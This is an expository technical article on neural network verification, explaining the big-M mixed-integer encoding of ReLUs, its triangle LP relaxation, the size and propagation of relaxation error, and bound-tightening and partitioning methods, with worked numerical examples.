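# Relaxed ReLU encodings in neural network verification: approximation error and spurious adversarial examples

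## Neural network verification and the exact encoding of a ReLU

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set, or finding an input on which it fails. Testing cannot provide such a proof, since the set usually contains infinitely many inputs. A verifier therefore passes a mathematical description of the network to a solver. A network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) can be described exactly by a system of linear inequalities in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Solving such a system can take a very long time. Allowing those variables to take fractional values makes the problem much easier, but the system then admits outputs that the network never produces.

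A ReLU network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights and adds the products to a constant, the bias, to get its pre-activation, z. It then applies the ReLU, y = max(0, z), which leaves a positive z unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The final layer usually has no ReLU, so its outputs can be negative. Training holds the inputs fixed and varies the weights. Fang and Serra (2026) point out in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* that optimising over a trained network instead treats the weights as constants and the inputs as unknowns.

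Verification is difficult because of the ReLU's kink at z = 0. Without it, neurons would only multiply and add, so the whole network would be a single linear function plus a constant, and finding its largest value over a box of inputs would be trivial.

### The verification query

A classifier has one output for each class and predicts the class whose output is largest. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns these outputs into probabilities, but verifiers can leave it out because it preserves the order of the outputs. The requirement researchers study most is robustness, which means that small changes to an input should not change the prediction. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the example of a self-driving car that misses a stop sign because someone has lightly defaced it.

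For images, a "small" change is often defined by the l-infinity ball of radius ε, in which each pixel may change by at most ε, independently of the others. Let x̂ be an image whose correct class is i. The permitted inputs are all x with −ε ≤ x_j − x̂_j ≤ ε for every pixel j, and 0 ≤ x_j ≤ 1 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. An adversarial example is a permitted input that the network assigns to a class other than i.

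The margin of a wrong class k is f_k(x) − f_i(x), the amount by which its output exceeds that of the correct class. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, pose verification as a search for the largest such margin:

maximise f_k(x) − f_i(x) over all permitted inputs x.

If the maximum is positive, the input that attains it is an adversarial example. A third class may have an even larger output there, but the prediction is still wrong. If the maximum is negative for every wrong class k, no adversarial example exists and the network is robust at x̂. A solver can stop once it has determined the sign. If it runs to the end, it also finds the worst margin that the permitted changes can cause, which is a measure of the network's sensitivity.

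Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, also encode the maximum over the wrong classes' outputs, so that a single problem covers all of those classes. They define a network's adversarial error as the share of test images at which it is not robust, including images it misclassifies without any perturbation.

### The big-M encoding

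The ball and the objective are already linear, and so is the step from one layer's outputs to the next layer's pre-activations. Only the ReLU is missing. Suppose that z always lies between two known numbers, l below zero and u above it. The big-M encoding adds one variable, the indicator a, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and imposes

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a),  a ∈ {0, 1}.

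The name "big-M" comes from the practice of writing M for a constant large enough to make an inequality redundant. Here, u and −l are those constants.

Take a neuron with z = x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, whose two inputs can each have any value from 0 to 1. Its pre-activation is smallest at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and largest at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, so l = −0.5 and u = 1.5. Each value of the indicator leaves a different set of inequalities:

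| Inequality | For this neuron | a = 0 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 |
| y ≥ z | y ≥ z | y ≥ z | y ≥ z |
| y ≤ u·a | y ≤ 1.5a | y ≤ 0 | y ≤ 1.5 |
| y ≤ z − l(1 − a) | y ≤ z + 0.5(1 − a) | y ≤ z + 0.5 | y ≤ z |

With a = 0, the first and third rows force y = 0. The second row then requires z ≤ 0, and the fourth requires z ≥ −0.5, which always holds. With a = 1, the second and fourth rows force y = z, the first requires z ≥ 0, and the third requires z ≤ 1.5, which always holds. Together, the two cases give exactly the graph of max(0, z) from −0.5 to 1.5. When z is nonzero, its sign determines a. At z = 0.6, setting a = 0 would require both y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0.6, so a must be 1 and y must be 0.6. At z = −0.3, setting a = 1 would require both y ≤ −0.3 and y ≥ 0, so a must be 0. At z = 0, both values of a work, and both give y = 0. Tjeng and colleagues prove the general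 case with the same argument, using l and u in place of the numbers.

Fang and Serra derive an equivalent system differently, in a way that makes the inequalities easier to remember. The ReLU adds y − z to bring a negative z up to zero. The encoding caps y at u·a and y − z at −l(1 − a), so the indicator a allows one of the two to be positive and holds the other at zero.

The constants l and u must be valid bounds on z. Setting u = 1 for the neuron above would require z ≤ 1 when a = 1, which would exclude every input that pushes z higher, along with any adversarial examples among them. Bounds that are too loose exclude no inputs while a is binary, but they slow the solver down and, if they are very large, cause numerical trouble. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a single "very large" M throughout when they tried a mixed-integer solver for comparison. Tjeng and colleagues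 tested a much milder loosening on a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, replacing l and u at each neuron with −M and M, where M was the larger of −l and u. The mean time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600.

### Bounds, and the neurons that need an indicator

The pre-activation bounds show which neurons need an indicator. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on for every permitted input and y = z. If u ≤ 0, it is off for every permitted input and y = 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, and one linear equation describes it exactly, so a verifier can delete it or fold it into the next layer's weights without loss. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable and needs an indicator, because its range includes the kink and no single linear equation fits both sides.

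Interval arithmetic is the quickest way to get l and u. The lower bound on z is the sum of each positive weight times the smallest value of its input, each negative weight times the largest value of its input, and the bias. The upper bound swaps smallest and largest. This method produced the bounds −0.5 and 1.5 above. In the first layer, these bounds are the tightest possible because the pixels can vary independently. From the second layer on, they are usually too wide because the outputs of one layer all depend on the same pixels and cannot all reach their extremes together. For example, if two first-layer neurons both compute max(0, x) for an x between −1 and 1, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other, the difference is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as unrelated and gives bounds of −1 and 1.

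Linear programming gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. A linear program (LP) maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, with no variable required to be a whole number. To bound z at some neuron, the verifier encodes all the layers before it, drops the requirement that the indicators be binary, and solves one LP for the minimum of z and another for the maximum. Dropping the requirement can only enlarge the set of solutions, so the bounds are always valid but not always the tightest. In the example, the bounds are −0.5 and 0.5. Keeping the indicators binary would give the true value, 0, but the verifier would have to solve a hard problem for every neuron before starting the main one.

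Tjeng and colleagues use interval arithmetic first and solve the LP only if the sign of z is still undetermined, because once a neuron is known to be stable, a tighter bound does not improve its encoding. On the MNIST classifier, this cut the mean time spent on bounds from 7.7 seconds per image to 3.4. They also compute the bounds over the ball around the particular image rather than over all possible images, since a neuron that switches on and off across the dataset may well stay on or stay off within a small ball. Without this restriction, the mean time per image was 58 seconds instead of 3.5.

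This greatly reduces the number of indicators. That classifier has 4,804 ReLUs, and with ε = 0.1 an average of only about 121 were unstable per image. A second network with the same architecture but different training had about 546 unstable ReLUs and a mean verification time of 136 seconds.

### Why the exact problem is hard

An encoding with linear constraints and some binary variables is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). With n unstable neurons there are up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and fixing any one of them leaves an ordinary linear program (LP). Solvers can usually rule out most patterns without checking each one, but there is good reason to think that no method can always do so.

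Katz and colleagues argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies a given set of linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds them quickly in every case. The proof turns any instance of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the task is to choose values that make every clause true. For three values q₁, q₂, q₃ that are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if at least one value is 1, and 0 otherwise. One ReLU can therefore evaluate one clause, 1 − x supplies a negation, and a final neuron adds up the clauses. Finding an input for which the sum equals the number of clauses amounts to solving the formula.

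Katz and colleagues' conclusion that the problem is NP-complete stands, but both halves of their original proof had gaps. Network inputs are continuous, so the hardness construction must also force each one close to 0 or 1. They tried to do this by requiring max(0, δ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + δ) to lie between 0 and a small δ, but x = 0.5 also meets this requirement, because both terms are 0. (Requiring max(0, 0.5 − x) + max(0, x − 0.5) to equal 0.5 does work, since between 0 and 1 only the endpoints satisfy it.) The other half of the proof assumes that a satisfying input can be checked quickly, without bounding how many digits that input might need. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired both halves and showed that the problem is already hard for networks with one layer. Its expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proved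 the missing bound directly and extended the hardness result to networks that use only ReLUs.

An adversarial example is a short certificate that a network is not robust, but nobody knows of a certificate of robustness that is short in every case.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports that an unsafe network is safe, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. Solving the MILP fully is both sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but real solvers work with small tolerances. A verifier that checks a larger set, containing every output the network can produce and some it cannot, is sound but incomplete. If this set contains no violation, the network is safe, but a violation in the set may be an output the network cannot produce, so the query stays open. In practice, a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some queries open, though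 a user can settle more of them by allowing more time.

In one of their best-known results, Tjeng and colleagues used the exact encoding to determine the exact adversarial error of an MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, which was 4.38% at ε = 0.1. In about ten hours on eight processors, they found either an adversarial example or a proof of robustness for every test image. Earlier methods had only bounded the error. Projected gradient descent, a strong attack that follows the network's gradient from a random starting point, found adversarial examples for 4.11% of the images, and the best earlier proof put the error at no more than 5.82%. The attack had therefore missed adversarial examples for 0.27% of the test set, or 27 of MNIST's 10,000 test images.

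The second network, which classifies small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, has 107,496 ReLUs. The solver ran out of time on 0.31% of the images, so the adversarial error at ε = 8/255 is known only to lie between 77.29% and 77.60%. These two results do not show that exact verification works regardless of network size, because both networks were trained to be provably robust, which leaves few neurons unstable relative to their size. A network with only 500 ReLUs, trained for robustness by another method, took 312 seconds per image on average, against 15 for the large one, and its adversarial error is known only to lie between 14.36% and 30.81%. The large network had more unstable neurons, about 1,900 against 300, but for an average image the bounds alone ruled out about seven of its ten classes and none of the small network's.

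The field has since moved towards methods that compute bounds on graphics processors and use branch and bound, a search that splits a problem into cases and discards those it can settle. α,β-CROWN led the regular track of the field's annual competition in 2026 with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points, ahead of Vibecheck (2,278.6) and PyRAT (1,813.6), according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer formulation.

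### Letting the indicator take fractional values

The relaxed encoding keeps all four inequalities but replaces a ∈ {0, 1} with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1. Making this change at every unstable neuron turns the MILP into an LP, which solvers can handle in polynomial time. Every real behaviour of the network still satisfies the constraints, so the relaxed maximum of a wrong class's margin is at least as large as the true maximum. A negative relaxed maximum for every wrong class therefore still proves robustness.

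A positive maximum violation in the relaxed problem does not by itself prove that a real adversarial example exists. For a neuron with input bounds l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, choosing a = 0.25 makes the two upper limits on y equal to 0.375 and z + 0.375. At z = 0, the inequalities therefore allow y = 0.375, although the real neuron outputs 0.

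## How far a fractional indicator lets a neuron's output stray from max(0, z)

In that example, no value of a allows more than 0.375, because increasing a raises one limit, u·a, but lowers the other, z − l(1 − a). The same trade-off sets the maximum at every other z, and eliminating a from the inequalities gives a formula for that maximum.

### From four inequalities to a triangle

Two of the four inequalities, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, do not contain a, so the relaxation leaves them as they were. Solving the other two for a gives a range. Since u is positive, y ≤ u·a means

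a ≥ y/u,

and since −l is positive, y ≤ z − l(1 − a) means

a ≤ (z − l − y)/(−l).

A suitable a exists only if the first limit does not exceed the second. Multiplying y/u ≤ (z − l − y)/(−l) by the positive number −l·u gives −l·y ≤ u(z − l) − u·y. Collecting the terms in y gives (u − l)y ≤ u(z − l), and so

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The indicator must also lie between 0 and 1, which requires y ≤ u and y ≤ z − l. Both already follow from the new inequality when z is between l and u. The relaxed encoding therefore allows exactly

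max(0, z) ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of y against z, the allowed points form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The two lower sides are the ReLU, and the top edge is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). On the top edge the two limits on a are equal, so a = (z − l)/(u − l).

Ehlers (2017) introduced the triangle relaxation in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* as three inequalities in the neuron's input and output. Tjeng and colleagues noted that relaxing the indicator in their exact encoding gives the same set. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, call this equivalence a folklore result and prove it slightly differently. They fix z and find the a that maximizes the smaller of the two upper limits on y. The maximum is where the two limits cross, because one rises with a and the other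 falls.

For given l and u, no linear inequalities on z and y alone can improve on the triangle. The solutions of a linear program form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. A convex set that contains the ReLU's graph includes (l, 0) and (u, u), so it must also include the triangle's top edge and everything between that edge and the graph. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir et al., 2019) describes the triangle as the best convex approximation available to a method that processes each ReLU separately. To shrink the triangle, a verifier needs tighter bounds, or constraints that involve the neuron's several inputs or several neurons at once.

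### The size of the residual

The residual, y − max(0, z), is the amount by which a relaxed solution breaks the ReLU rule at one neuron. Its largest value at a given z is the height of the triangle there. For z ≤ 0 the real output is 0, so the height is that of the top edge:

u(z − l)/(u − l).

For z ≥ 0 the real output is z, and subtracting it leaves

u(z − l)/(u − l) − z = −l(u − z)/(u − l).

The first expression rises from 0 at z = l, and the second falls back to 0 at z = u. They meet at the kink, z = 0, where the residual peaks at

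−lu/(u − l).

The triangle's area is half its width, u − l, times this peak, or −lu/2. For the neuron with l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, the top edge is y = 0.75(z + 0.5), and the limits are as follows:

| z | Real output | Largest relaxed output | Largest residual | a on the top edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
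| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

The peak deviation is always smaller than both u and −l, and at least half the smaller of the two. If the range of z extends only slightly past zero on one side, the neuron's output can therefore stray only slightly, however far the range extends on the other side. With bounds of −0.01 and 1.5, for example, the peak is about 0.0099. Among ranges of the same width, the symmetric one has the largest peak, a quarter of the width.

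A relaxed output can be too large but never too small, because the relaxation keeps the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. When a neuron feeds directly into the margin that the verifier is maximising, a positive weight pushes y up towards the top edge of the relaxation, while a negative weight pushes y down, at lowest to the correct value, max(0, z). Liao and colleagues use this fact to identify neurons whose exact encoding would not improve the bound. For neurons in earlier layers, whether raising or lowering y increases the margin depends on the layers in between.

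### What a fractional indicator means

If a is 0 or 1, the inequalities are those of the exact encoding and the residual is 0, so a positive residual requires a fractional a. But a can also be fractional when the residual is 0. At z = 0.5, the example neuron's correct output is y = 0.5. The limits derived above become a ≥ 0.5/1.5 and a ≤ (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5)/0.5, so any a from 1/3 to 1 is compatible with this output. At z = −0.25 and y = 0, any a from 0 to 0.5 is allowed. The solver may return any value in these ranges, because a appears in no other constraint and is not part of the verification query's objective.

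A verifier that counted every fractional indicator as an error would therefore flag neurons that behave correctly. It should instead check the residual, which is the difference between y and max(0, z) in the relaxed solution. This tests each neuron only against its own z, which may be wrong because of errors in earlier layers.

On the top edge, a is the fraction of the distance from l to u at which z lies, so it changes when the bounds change. At z = 0, the same neuron has a = 0.25 with bounds of −0.5 and 1.5, but a = 0.5 with bounds of −10 and 10. Below the top edge, more than one value of a is possible for the same z and output. A value of 0.25 does not mean that the neuron has a 25% chance of being on or is a quarter active, because a relaxed solution contains one particular input, and the real neuron has one particular output on that input.

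Geometrically, a is a mixing weight. The point (0, 0.375) is three quarters of the corner (−0.5, 0) plus one quarter of the corner (1.5, 1.5). The real neuron can produce either corner but not this weighted average of them, because the network processes one input at a time.

Modelling partly active neurons requires another variable. In *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming*, ElAraby, Wolf and Carvalho (2020) wanted to find neurons they could remove from a network with little loss of accuracy. They kept the binary indicator and added a continuous importance score, s, between 0 and 1. When an unstable neuron is on, their constraints set its output to z − (1 − s)u instead of z, so lowering s weakens the neuron. By contrast, a fractional a only lets y exceed the correct value. Each neuron also has a single s for all the data points in the problem,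 but a separate indicator for each one.

### What loose constants cost

Bounds that are valid but too wide leave the encoding exact while a is binary, but they enlarge the triangle once a can be fractional. For a neuron whose pre-activation actually ranges from −1 to 1, setting l = −1 and u = 1 gives a maximum residual of 0.5. If the verifier instead uses a symmetric constant M = 10, so that l = −10 and u = 10, the maximum is 5. The triangle's top edge becomes y = (z + 10)/2, which is at least 4.5 above the correct output for every z the neuron can take. At z = 1, the relaxed output can be as large as 5.5, although the true output never exceeds 1.

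Even setting M to the larger of −l and u can greatly increase the peak residual. For the neuron with l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, it replaces the lower bound of −0.5 with −1.5 and doubles the peak from 0.375 to 0.75. For the nearly stable neuron with bounds of −0.01 and 1.5, it raises the peak from 0.0099 to 0.75, a factor of about 75. The residual was small because one bound was close to zero, and using the same M for both bounds discards that information.

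This matters for exact verifiers too, because a MILP solver spends most of its search on relaxed problems. At each node of its search tree, it has fixed some indicators and relaxed the rest, and it solves the resulting LP to find out whether it can discard the node. Larger triangles make the LP less informative, so the solver discards fewer nodes. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect in an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system at a time. The total times given earlier for their MNIST classifier come from this experiment and break down as follows:

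| Version | Mean time finding bounds | Mean time solving the MILP | Mean nodes | Median nodes | Images timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.91 | 0 | 0% |
| Bounds computed over all valid images | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 649.63 | 65 | 0.47% |
| Symmetric constants | 4,465.11 s | 133.03 s | 1,279.06 | 105 | 3.00% |

The solver explored no nodes for at least half of the images when the constants were tight. With bounds computed over all valid images, more neurons are unstable and their triangles are larger, and the mean solving time rose about 700-fold. The 1.49 seconds in that row excludes 3,593 seconds that the verifier spent once computing bounds it could reuse for every image.

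Symmetric constants increased the number of nodes even more, but nearly all of the extra time went into finding the bounds. This is probably because the LPs for these bounds contain the relaxed encodings of the earlier layers. Large triangles in one layer produce wide bounds in the next, so fewer neurons are stable and more of them need the slow LP step. The exact ratios come from one small classifier trained to be provably robust and may not hold for other networks.

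### Cheaper relaxations with one lower line

Even with tight bounds, solving an LP over a large network is slow. Several widely used verifiers avoid the LP by keeping the triangle's top edge and replacing its two lower sides with a single line, y ≥ αz, for some slope α between 0 and 1. (α is unrelated to the indicator a.) This line is never above max(0, z), so the enlarged set still contains every pair (z, y) the neuron can produce, and the bounds remain valid.

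With a single lower line per neuron, a verifier can bound the network's output by substitution. To find an upper bound on a margin, it writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, then replaces each output with its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. The result is a linear expression in that layer's pre-activations, and hence in the outputs of the layer before. Repeating the step gives an expression in the network's inputs, which the verifier maximizes over a box by setting each input to whichever of its two extreme values makes the sum larger. With two lower lines per neuron, the verifier would have a choice of line at every negative weight, and the number of expressions could multiply from layer to layer. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, give this growth as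 their reason for allowing only one lower line in their verifier, DeepPoly.

DeepPoly sets α to either 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area. Keeping y ≥ 0 gives an area of u(u − l)/2, and keeping y ≥ z gives −l(u − l)/2, so DeepPoly keeps y ≥ 0 when u ≤ −l and y ≥ z otherwise. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN for ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and arctan networks. CROWN follows the same rule for ReLUs except when u = −l, where the two areas are equal. An intermediate slope cannot give a smaller area than both extremes, because the line y = αz adds α·l²/2 to the triangle on the left of the kink and (1 − α)u²/2 on the right, and the sum of these is linear in α. The older method Fast-Lin uses an intermediate slope, α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the top edge.

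The options compare as follows for the neuron with l = −0.5 and u = 1.5. The excess is how far y can be above max(0, z), and the shortfall is how far it can be below.

| Lower limit on y | Where it is used | Largest excess | Largest shortfall | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z | Triangle | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| y ≥ z | DeepPoly and CROWN for this neuron | 0.375 | 0.5, at z = −0.5 | 0.5 |
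| y ≥ 0.75z | Fast-Lin | 0.375 | 0.375, at both ends | 0.75 |
| y ≥ 0 | DeepPoly and CROWN when u < −l | 0.375 | 1.5, at z = 1.5 | 1.5 |

The neuron's output can now fall below max(0, z) as well as rise above it. With y ≥ z as the only lower limit, the output can be as low as −0.5, which no ReLU can produce. Singh and colleagues therefore set the lower bound on y to l in this case, and point out that 0 would be incorrect. With y ≥ 0 as the only lower limit, the output can be 0 even when z = 1.5. A neuron with a negative weight in the margin can now cause an error, though it causes none in the triangle relaxation.

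The choice of slope affects how large a perturbation a verifier can certify. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin by measuring the largest perturbation for which each method could prove that a network would not switch to a randomly chosen wrong class. They averaged the results over 100 images, excluding misclassified ones. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average l-infinity perturbation CROWN could certify was 21% larger (0.00997 against 0.00823), and on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network it was 26% larger. CROWN also took longer, averaging 3.6 seconds against 1.5 on the first network and 16.7 against 9.0 on the second.

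Minimizing the area between the lines is only a rule of thumb, because it weights every point between them equally, whereas the final bound depends on the points that the rest of the network makes relevant. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore start from some α for each unstable neuron, compute the bound, and use its gradient to adjust the slopes and tighten it. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so they can stop at any point without risking a false proof. Later work, including *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024), calls this method α-CROWN, which is the source of the α in α,β-CROWN.

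With the best slopes, and with l and u held fixed, the bound equals that of the LP over the full triangles. Each constraint y ≥ αz is a weighted average of the triangle's two lower sides, with weight α on y ≥ z and 1 − α on y ≥ 0. An LP's optimum can always be proved by adding up its constraints with suitable weights, so choosing the best slopes amounts to finding those weights. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier result that identifies the slopes with the variables of the LP's dual problem, which is the search for such weights.

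Xu and colleagues' method can give a tighter bound than the LP. An LP verifier usually computes l and u once, with a fast method, and then solves with the resulting triangles fixed. Xu and colleagues also adjust the slopes to tighten l and u at the intermediate neurons, which shrinks the triangles. The substitutions run efficiently on graphics processors, and their complete verifier, which combines them with branch and bound, was about 30 times faster than a basic version that solved an LP for each case.

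## How the error spreads through layers and exaggerates the network's sensitivity

A residual at one neuron affects the network's output in two ways. First, the next layer multiplies the residual by a weight and adds it to the weighted residuals of the other neurons, so an output that is too high makes the next pre-activation too high, or too low if the weight is negative. Second, a verifier that computes the bounds l and u for a deeper neuron from relaxed earlier layers gets a range that is too wide, which gives that neuron a larger triangle and a larger residual.

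### A constant network that looks sensitive

Take one input x between −1 and 1, and three first-layer neurons:

y₁ = max(0, x),  y₂ = max(0, −x),  y₃ = max(0, x + 1).

A neuron in the next layer has the pre-activation z = y₁ − y₂ − y₃ + 1. The difference y₁ − y₂ always equals x, and y₃ equals x + 1 because x + 1 is never negative. So z = x − (x + 1) + 1 = 0 for every input.

In the relaxed encoding, y₃ is stable and keeps its exact equation, but y₁ and y₂ are unstable, each with bounds of −1 and 1. Their triangles allow

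max(0, x) ≤ y₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2  and  max(0, −x) ≤ y₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Substituting y₃ = x + 1 leaves z = y₁ − y₂ − x. To maximise z, the solver sets y₁ to the upper edge of its relaxation and y₂ to its correct value. This gives (1 − x)/2 when x is positive and (1 + x)/2 when x is negative, so the maximum is 0.5, at x = 0. Swapping the roles of y₁ and y₂ gives a minimum of −0.5. Interval arithmetic gives looser bounds because it also drops the dependence of y₃ on x.

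| Method | Range of z | Peak residual of a ReLU applied to z |
|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0 only | 0 |
| LP relaxation | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Interval arithmetic | −2 to 2 | 1 |

A constant function now looks sensitive to its input, and a ReLU applied to z looks unstable although its real output, y₄, is always 0. With the LP's bounds, the top edge of the ReLU's triangle is (z + 0.5)/2, so y₄ can reach 0.5 at z = 0.5. This error comes entirely from the error in z. If the verifier instead builds the triangle from the interval bounds, the top edge is (z + 2)/2. The first-layer constraints still limit z to at most 0.5, but y₄ can now reach 1.25, and the extra 0.75 comes entirely from the looser bounds.

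Multiplying the second layer's weights and bias by a positive number k multiplies the false range by k and leaves the real function at 0. With k = 100, the LP's range is −50 to 50. Knowing how much the real output varies is therefore not enough to bound the relaxation error.

Stacking copies of this construction can make the error grow with depth. Suppose the value v entering a block has computed bounds of −r and r. The block applies ReLUs to v, −v and v + r to get y₁, y₂ and y₃, and outputs k(y₁ − y₂ − y₃ + r), which is again always 0. By the same argument as before, the LP's range for this output is −kr/2 to kr/2, so each block multiplies the false range by k/2. With k = 6 and an input between −1 and 1, the range after five blocks is −243 to 243. With k below 2, the false range shrinks from block to block.

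### A worst-case bound for one hidden layer

If the network has a single hidden layer, the error can only travel through the weights, and it has a simple ceiling. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification*, consider the problem of maximising a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' outputs, Σ cᵢyᵢ, and bound the relaxation error by

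Σ max(cᵢ, 0) · (−lᵢuᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

Each term is a neuron's peak residual multiplied by its weight, if that weight is positive.

The proof is short. Let x̃ be the input in the relaxed solution and ỹᵢ the relaxed outputs. The real network can also process x̃, and the value it produces there cannot exceed the real maximum. The relaxation error is therefore at most the relaxed value minus the real value at the same input x̃, which is

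Σ cᵢ(ỹᵢ − max(0, zᵢ)),

where zᵢ is neuron i's pre-activation at x̃. Each bracket is a residual, so it lies between 0 and the peak −lᵢuᵢ/(uᵢ − lᵢ). A positive cᵢ contributes at most cᵢ times the peak, and a negative cᵢ contributes at most 0.

Anderson and colleagues instead compare the relaxed solution with the real optimum, so their theorem assumes that the two problems share an optimal input. In an extended version, *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), Anderson, Ma and colleagues drop this assumption and obtain a looser bound that grows with the distance between the two optimal inputs, up to Σ |cᵢ|uᵢ. They then return to the tighter formula, arguing that the two inputs should nearly coincide in practice. Comparing both networks at x̃ makes this argument unnecessary, because the tighter formula then holds regardless of where the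 two optima are.

In the constant network, only y₁ has a positive weight in z, and its peak residual is 0.5, so the bound is 0.5, the same as the LP's error. But the bound can also be much larger than the error. Maximising max(0, x) over the same inputs gives 1 in both the real and the relaxed problem, because the optimum is at x = 1, where the triangle's upper and lower edges meet. The error is 0, but the bound is still 0.5. The error equals the bound only when the relaxed optimum is at the kink of every unstable neuron with a positive weight.

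### Shrinking and partitioning the input set

The bound falls as the set of permitted inputs gets smaller. Anderson and colleagues show that if a subset of the inputs has pre-activation bounds αl and αu, for some α between 0 and 1, then the worst-case error over that subset is α times as large. This follows from the formula because its numerator is multiplied by α² and its denominator by α.

Shrinking an l-infinity ball around an image usually does better than this. Let a first-layer neuron have pre-activation m at the centre of the ball, and let s be the sum of the absolute values of its weights. If the ball does not extend beyond the permitted pixel values, l = m − εs and u = m + εs, and the peak residual is

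(ε²s² − m²)/(2εs).

When m = 0, the peak error is proportional to ε. Otherwise, as ε shrinks, the peak error falls faster than ε and reaches 0 at ε = |m|/s, where the neuron becomes stable. The earlier neuron z = x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, with inputs from 0 to 1, has m = 0.5, s = 2 and ε = 0.5, so its peak error is 0.375. Halving ε to 0.25 changes its bounds to 0 and 1 and reduces the error to 0.

A verifier has to cover all the permitted inputs, so it cannot choose a smaller ball, but it can split the ball into parts, solve one LP for each part with bounds computed for that part, and take the largest result. This is still a valid upper bound because the parts cover the whole ball. It is also never looser than the bound from a single LP, because tighter values of l and u give a triangle that lies inside the old one.

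Anderson and colleagues prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, a suitable partition of the inputs eliminates the error. They group the inputs by which neurons have non-negative pre-activations. Every neuron is stable within a group, so the LP is exact there, and the largest maximum across the groups is the true maximum for the whole input set.

With n neurons this can require 2ⁿ LPs, though many groups may be empty. The constant network has three neurons but needs only two groups, because y₁ and y₂ share a kink at x = 0 and y₃ is always on. The LP for x ≥ 0 has y₁ = x and y₂ = 0, the LP for x < 0 has y₁ = 0 and y₂ = −x, and both give z = 0. Cutting at x = 0.5 instead leaves the kink inside the larger part and only narrows the false range to −1/3 to 1/3.

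When 2ⁿ LPs are too many to solve, Anderson and colleagues propose a single cut along the kink of the neuron with the largest term in the worst-case bound, which removes that term from the bound. This choice minimises the bound but not necessarily the error itself. In the extended version, they prove that choosing the first-layer neurons whose cuts minimise the error is NP-hard.

The single cut was tested on a classifier for the Iris dataset, which has four measurements per flower and three species. The network had one layer of three ReLUs and a test accuracy of 97%. For ten flowers and ε = 0.1, the LP without a cut gave a positive maximum for all ten, so it certified none. Cutting along the best neuron's kink made the maximum negative for all ten, which proves robustness. Cutting along the worst neuron's kink gave the same bound as no cut. The average time rose from 0.26 to 0.48 seconds,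 as expected from solving two LPs in turn.

This is an easy case for the method. The network's outputs are themselves ReLUs, so the margin of one wrong class over the correct class has only one positive weight, and a single cut can remove the whole worst-case bound. On larger random networks, with 100 neurons in the first hidden layer, Anderson and colleagues describe the improvement from one cut as between 5% and 10%, but it was smaller for five of their twelve networks, including one where it was zero.

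### What happens with more layers

The worst-case bound does not extend to deeper networks. Its proof assumes that the relaxed and real networks have the same pre-activations at the same input, which is no longer true once an earlier layer has residuals. When Anderson and colleagues added a layer of five neurons to the Iris classifier, the formula underestimated the last layer's error for a few of the ten flowers.

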